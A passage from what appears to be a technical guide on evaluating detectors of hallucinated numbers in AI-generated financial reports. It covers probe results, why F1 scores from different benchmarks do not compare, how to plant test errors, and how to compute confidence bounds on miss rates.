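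As a filter, though, the probe would miss many errors. Qwen3-8B got about 30% of the questions wrong. A reviewer who read the fifth of its answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong would catch 45% of the errors, and about 21% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. These models are much smaller than the best current ones, and Wang had switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so the error rates would not apply to a newer system.

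The grading was also too lenient for a check on hallucinated numbers. An answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the right value, even if it first had to be multiplied or divided by 100 or 1,000. Alder's net income of $96.4 billion would have passed. Most of the matches that depended on such a factor were harmless, because the benchmark stores percentages as decimals. When Wang counted the doubtful ones as errors, the probe's lead on FinQA was about the same or larger.

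In Wang's control experiments, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still had an AUROC of 0.625. The probe must have picked up superficial features of the text, such as the type of question, so an AUROC of 0.70 on these questions is less impressive than it seems. Moving a trained probe between FinQA and TAT-QA lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually enough to make it worse than the simple signals. Mirajkar's probe performed almost as well when moved between two sets of invented questions, which suggests that invented questions can overstate how well a detector transfers.

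### Why scores from different tests cannot be ranked

Differences between published F1 scores mostly reflect the tests used, so scores from different tests don't reliably show which detector is better. GPT-4o had an F1 of 95.0% on Guo and colleagues' claims but 73.3% on K-FinHallu. Llama 3.3 70B had 91.6% on PHANTOM's short passages, where it had the advantage of having written the answers, and 75.6% on K-FinHallu. The same problem affects comparisons between FinGround (91.4%), Tan and colleagues' Phi-4 (97.5%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash on K-FinHallu (86.0%).

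Differences in the share of wrong answers alone can reorder such a list. The last two columns of the table give the F1 for flagging everything and for a hypothetical detector with a fixed 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate.

| Test | Origin of the errors | Share wrong | F1, flagging everything | F1, imaginary detector |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues | a model told to make nine kinds of error | 89% | 94% | 88% |
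| PHANTOM | a model told to hallucinate | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| K-FinHallu | small edits by two models | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| HalluBench | a model's own mistakes | 32% | 49% | 80% |
| Wang, Qwen3-8B on FinQA | a model's own mistakes | 30% | 46% | 79% |
| 1,000 figures with 20 errors | | 2% | 4% | 24% |

The imaginary detector is the same in every row, yet its F1 ranges from 24% to 88%. On Chen and colleagues' cases, a program that flags everything would get a higher F1.

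The published scores also differ in ways that no formula can correct. Kumar and colleagues, who built HalluBench, calculated F1 for recognising grounded answers, while Cho and colleagues calculated it for finding hallucinated ones. FinGround's score is for single claims, and PHANTOM's is for whole answers. Some detectors received the right passage, others had to find it in a long filing, and one received the correct answer. Errors that a model makes on request may also be easier to spot than ones it makes by accident.

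Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, because the study tests every detector on the same cases. Even then, the ranking may not hold for a different kind of error or document. The safest use of published results is to choose two or three detectors to test on one's own reports.

### Testing a detector with planted errors

The test needs both real outputs and planted errors. The real outputs are a random sample of figures from the team's own system that people have checked against the source. They show how often the detector flags correct figures and what kinds of mistake the system makes, but they rarely contain enough errors to measure recall precisely. If the sample has only 20 errors and the detector catches 18, its true recall could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

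One way to test a detector is to plant errors in correct text, such as "Revenue rose 12.0% to $1.28 billion. Gross margin was 39.0%, operating income $141.3 million and net income $96.4 million." Each error changes one thing.

| Kind of error | Correct version | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | operating income $141.3 million | operating income $114.7 million |
| Wrong row | net income $96.4 million | net income $141.3 million |
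| Wrong scale | net income $96.4 million | net income $96.4 billion |
| Wrong sign | revenue rose 12.0% | revenue fell 12.0% |
| Wrong calculation | gross margin 39.0% | gross margin 41.2% |
| Near miss | gross margin 39.0% | gross margin 39.1% |
| Wrong label | gross margin 39.0% | operating margin 39.0% |
| No evidence | net income $96.4 million | same text, but no net income row in the source |

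The last row is based on an idea from Cho and colleagues, who left some answers unchanged and replaced the passages with similar ones that lacked the information. The generated text contains no sign of the error, so only a detector that checks the source can catch it.

A test should include near misses of several sizes, starting just outside the rounding interval. FinGround had lower recall on such values, which shows that a test without them would make a detector look better than it is.

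A program should plant the errors wherever a simple substitution is enough, because models don't always make a mistake when told to. Chen and colleagues made 454 attempts to produce a numerical error, and 54 of them yielded no confirmed hallucination. For errors that require rewriting, two or more models are better than one, because the difficulty of K-FinHallu's irrelevant answers depended heavily on which model wrote them. Either way, the planted text should have the same length and number format as the original.

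The team can easily check whether the planted errors contain accidental clues by running the detector again with another company's report as the source. The detector then has no evidence for or against any figure, so its AUROC for separating planted errors from the originals should be close to 0.5. A much higher AUROC means that the detector is reacting to the wording. The team should leave out the few errors that are visible in the text alone, such as a net income larger than revenue.

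The reports in the final test must be new to the detector. If the team has used a report to write rules, train a model or choose a cut-off, the detector may do better on it than on unfamiliar ones. In Wang's study, putting questions about the same document in both the training and test data raised AUROC by up to 0.03. Splitting by document is not quite enough for annual reports, because each one repeats the previous year's figures; Alder's FY2025 table, for example, contains the whole FY2024 income statement. A better split keeps some companies entirely for the test and includes a reporting period later than any used in development.

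The correct figures in the test should be varied too, and include rounded amounts, ratios that the source does not state, synonyms such as "turnover", negative numbers in brackets and figures that the company has restated. Otherwise the measured false-alarm rate will be too low. It also helps to rewrite a correct figure in another valid form, such as "$1,284.6 million" for "$1.28 billion", and confirm that the detector still accepts it.

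### How many errors to plant

If a detector catches all *n* planted errors, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate *m* is the value at which a perfect result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a detector catches all 300 errors in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 1.0%, or approximately 3/*n* for *n* errors. The bound rises to about 1.6% if the detector misses one of the 300, and to about 2.6% if it misses three.

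A test with 300 planted errors gives a weaker bound for each kind of error if it covers many kinds. With six kinds and 50 examples of each, a perfect score gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the miss rate for each kind. A team that needs a bound of 1% for scale errors has to plant 300 scale errors.

The formula also assumes the errors are independent trials. Suppose the 300 errors come from 30 reports, and the detector tends to miss all the errors in a report when it misreads the main table. The test is then closer to 30 trials than 300, and the bound for a perfect result is about 9.5%. Planting one or two errors in each of many reports gives more information than planting ten in each of a few.

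To estimate the miss rate in actual use, the team has to weight each kind of error by how often its system makes it. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*<sub>k</sub> of the real errors and the detector misses a proportion *m*<sub>k</sub> of them, the overall miss rate is

*m* = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>*m*<sub>k</sub>.

Chen and colleagues' original judge missed 6.8% of numerical errors and 38.2% of reasoning errors. It would miss about 10% of a system's errors if 90% were numerical and 10% were reasoning errors, and about 35% if those proportions were reversed. The proportions used in this calculation have to come from the random sample of real outputs.

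No weighting can account for a kind of error the team never planted. A detector that catches all 300 altered digits and wrong scales could still accept every figure a company has since restated, or every one-member figure presented as a group total. When a reviewer finds a new kind of error in a real report, the team should add examples of it to the test before next changing the detector or the model.
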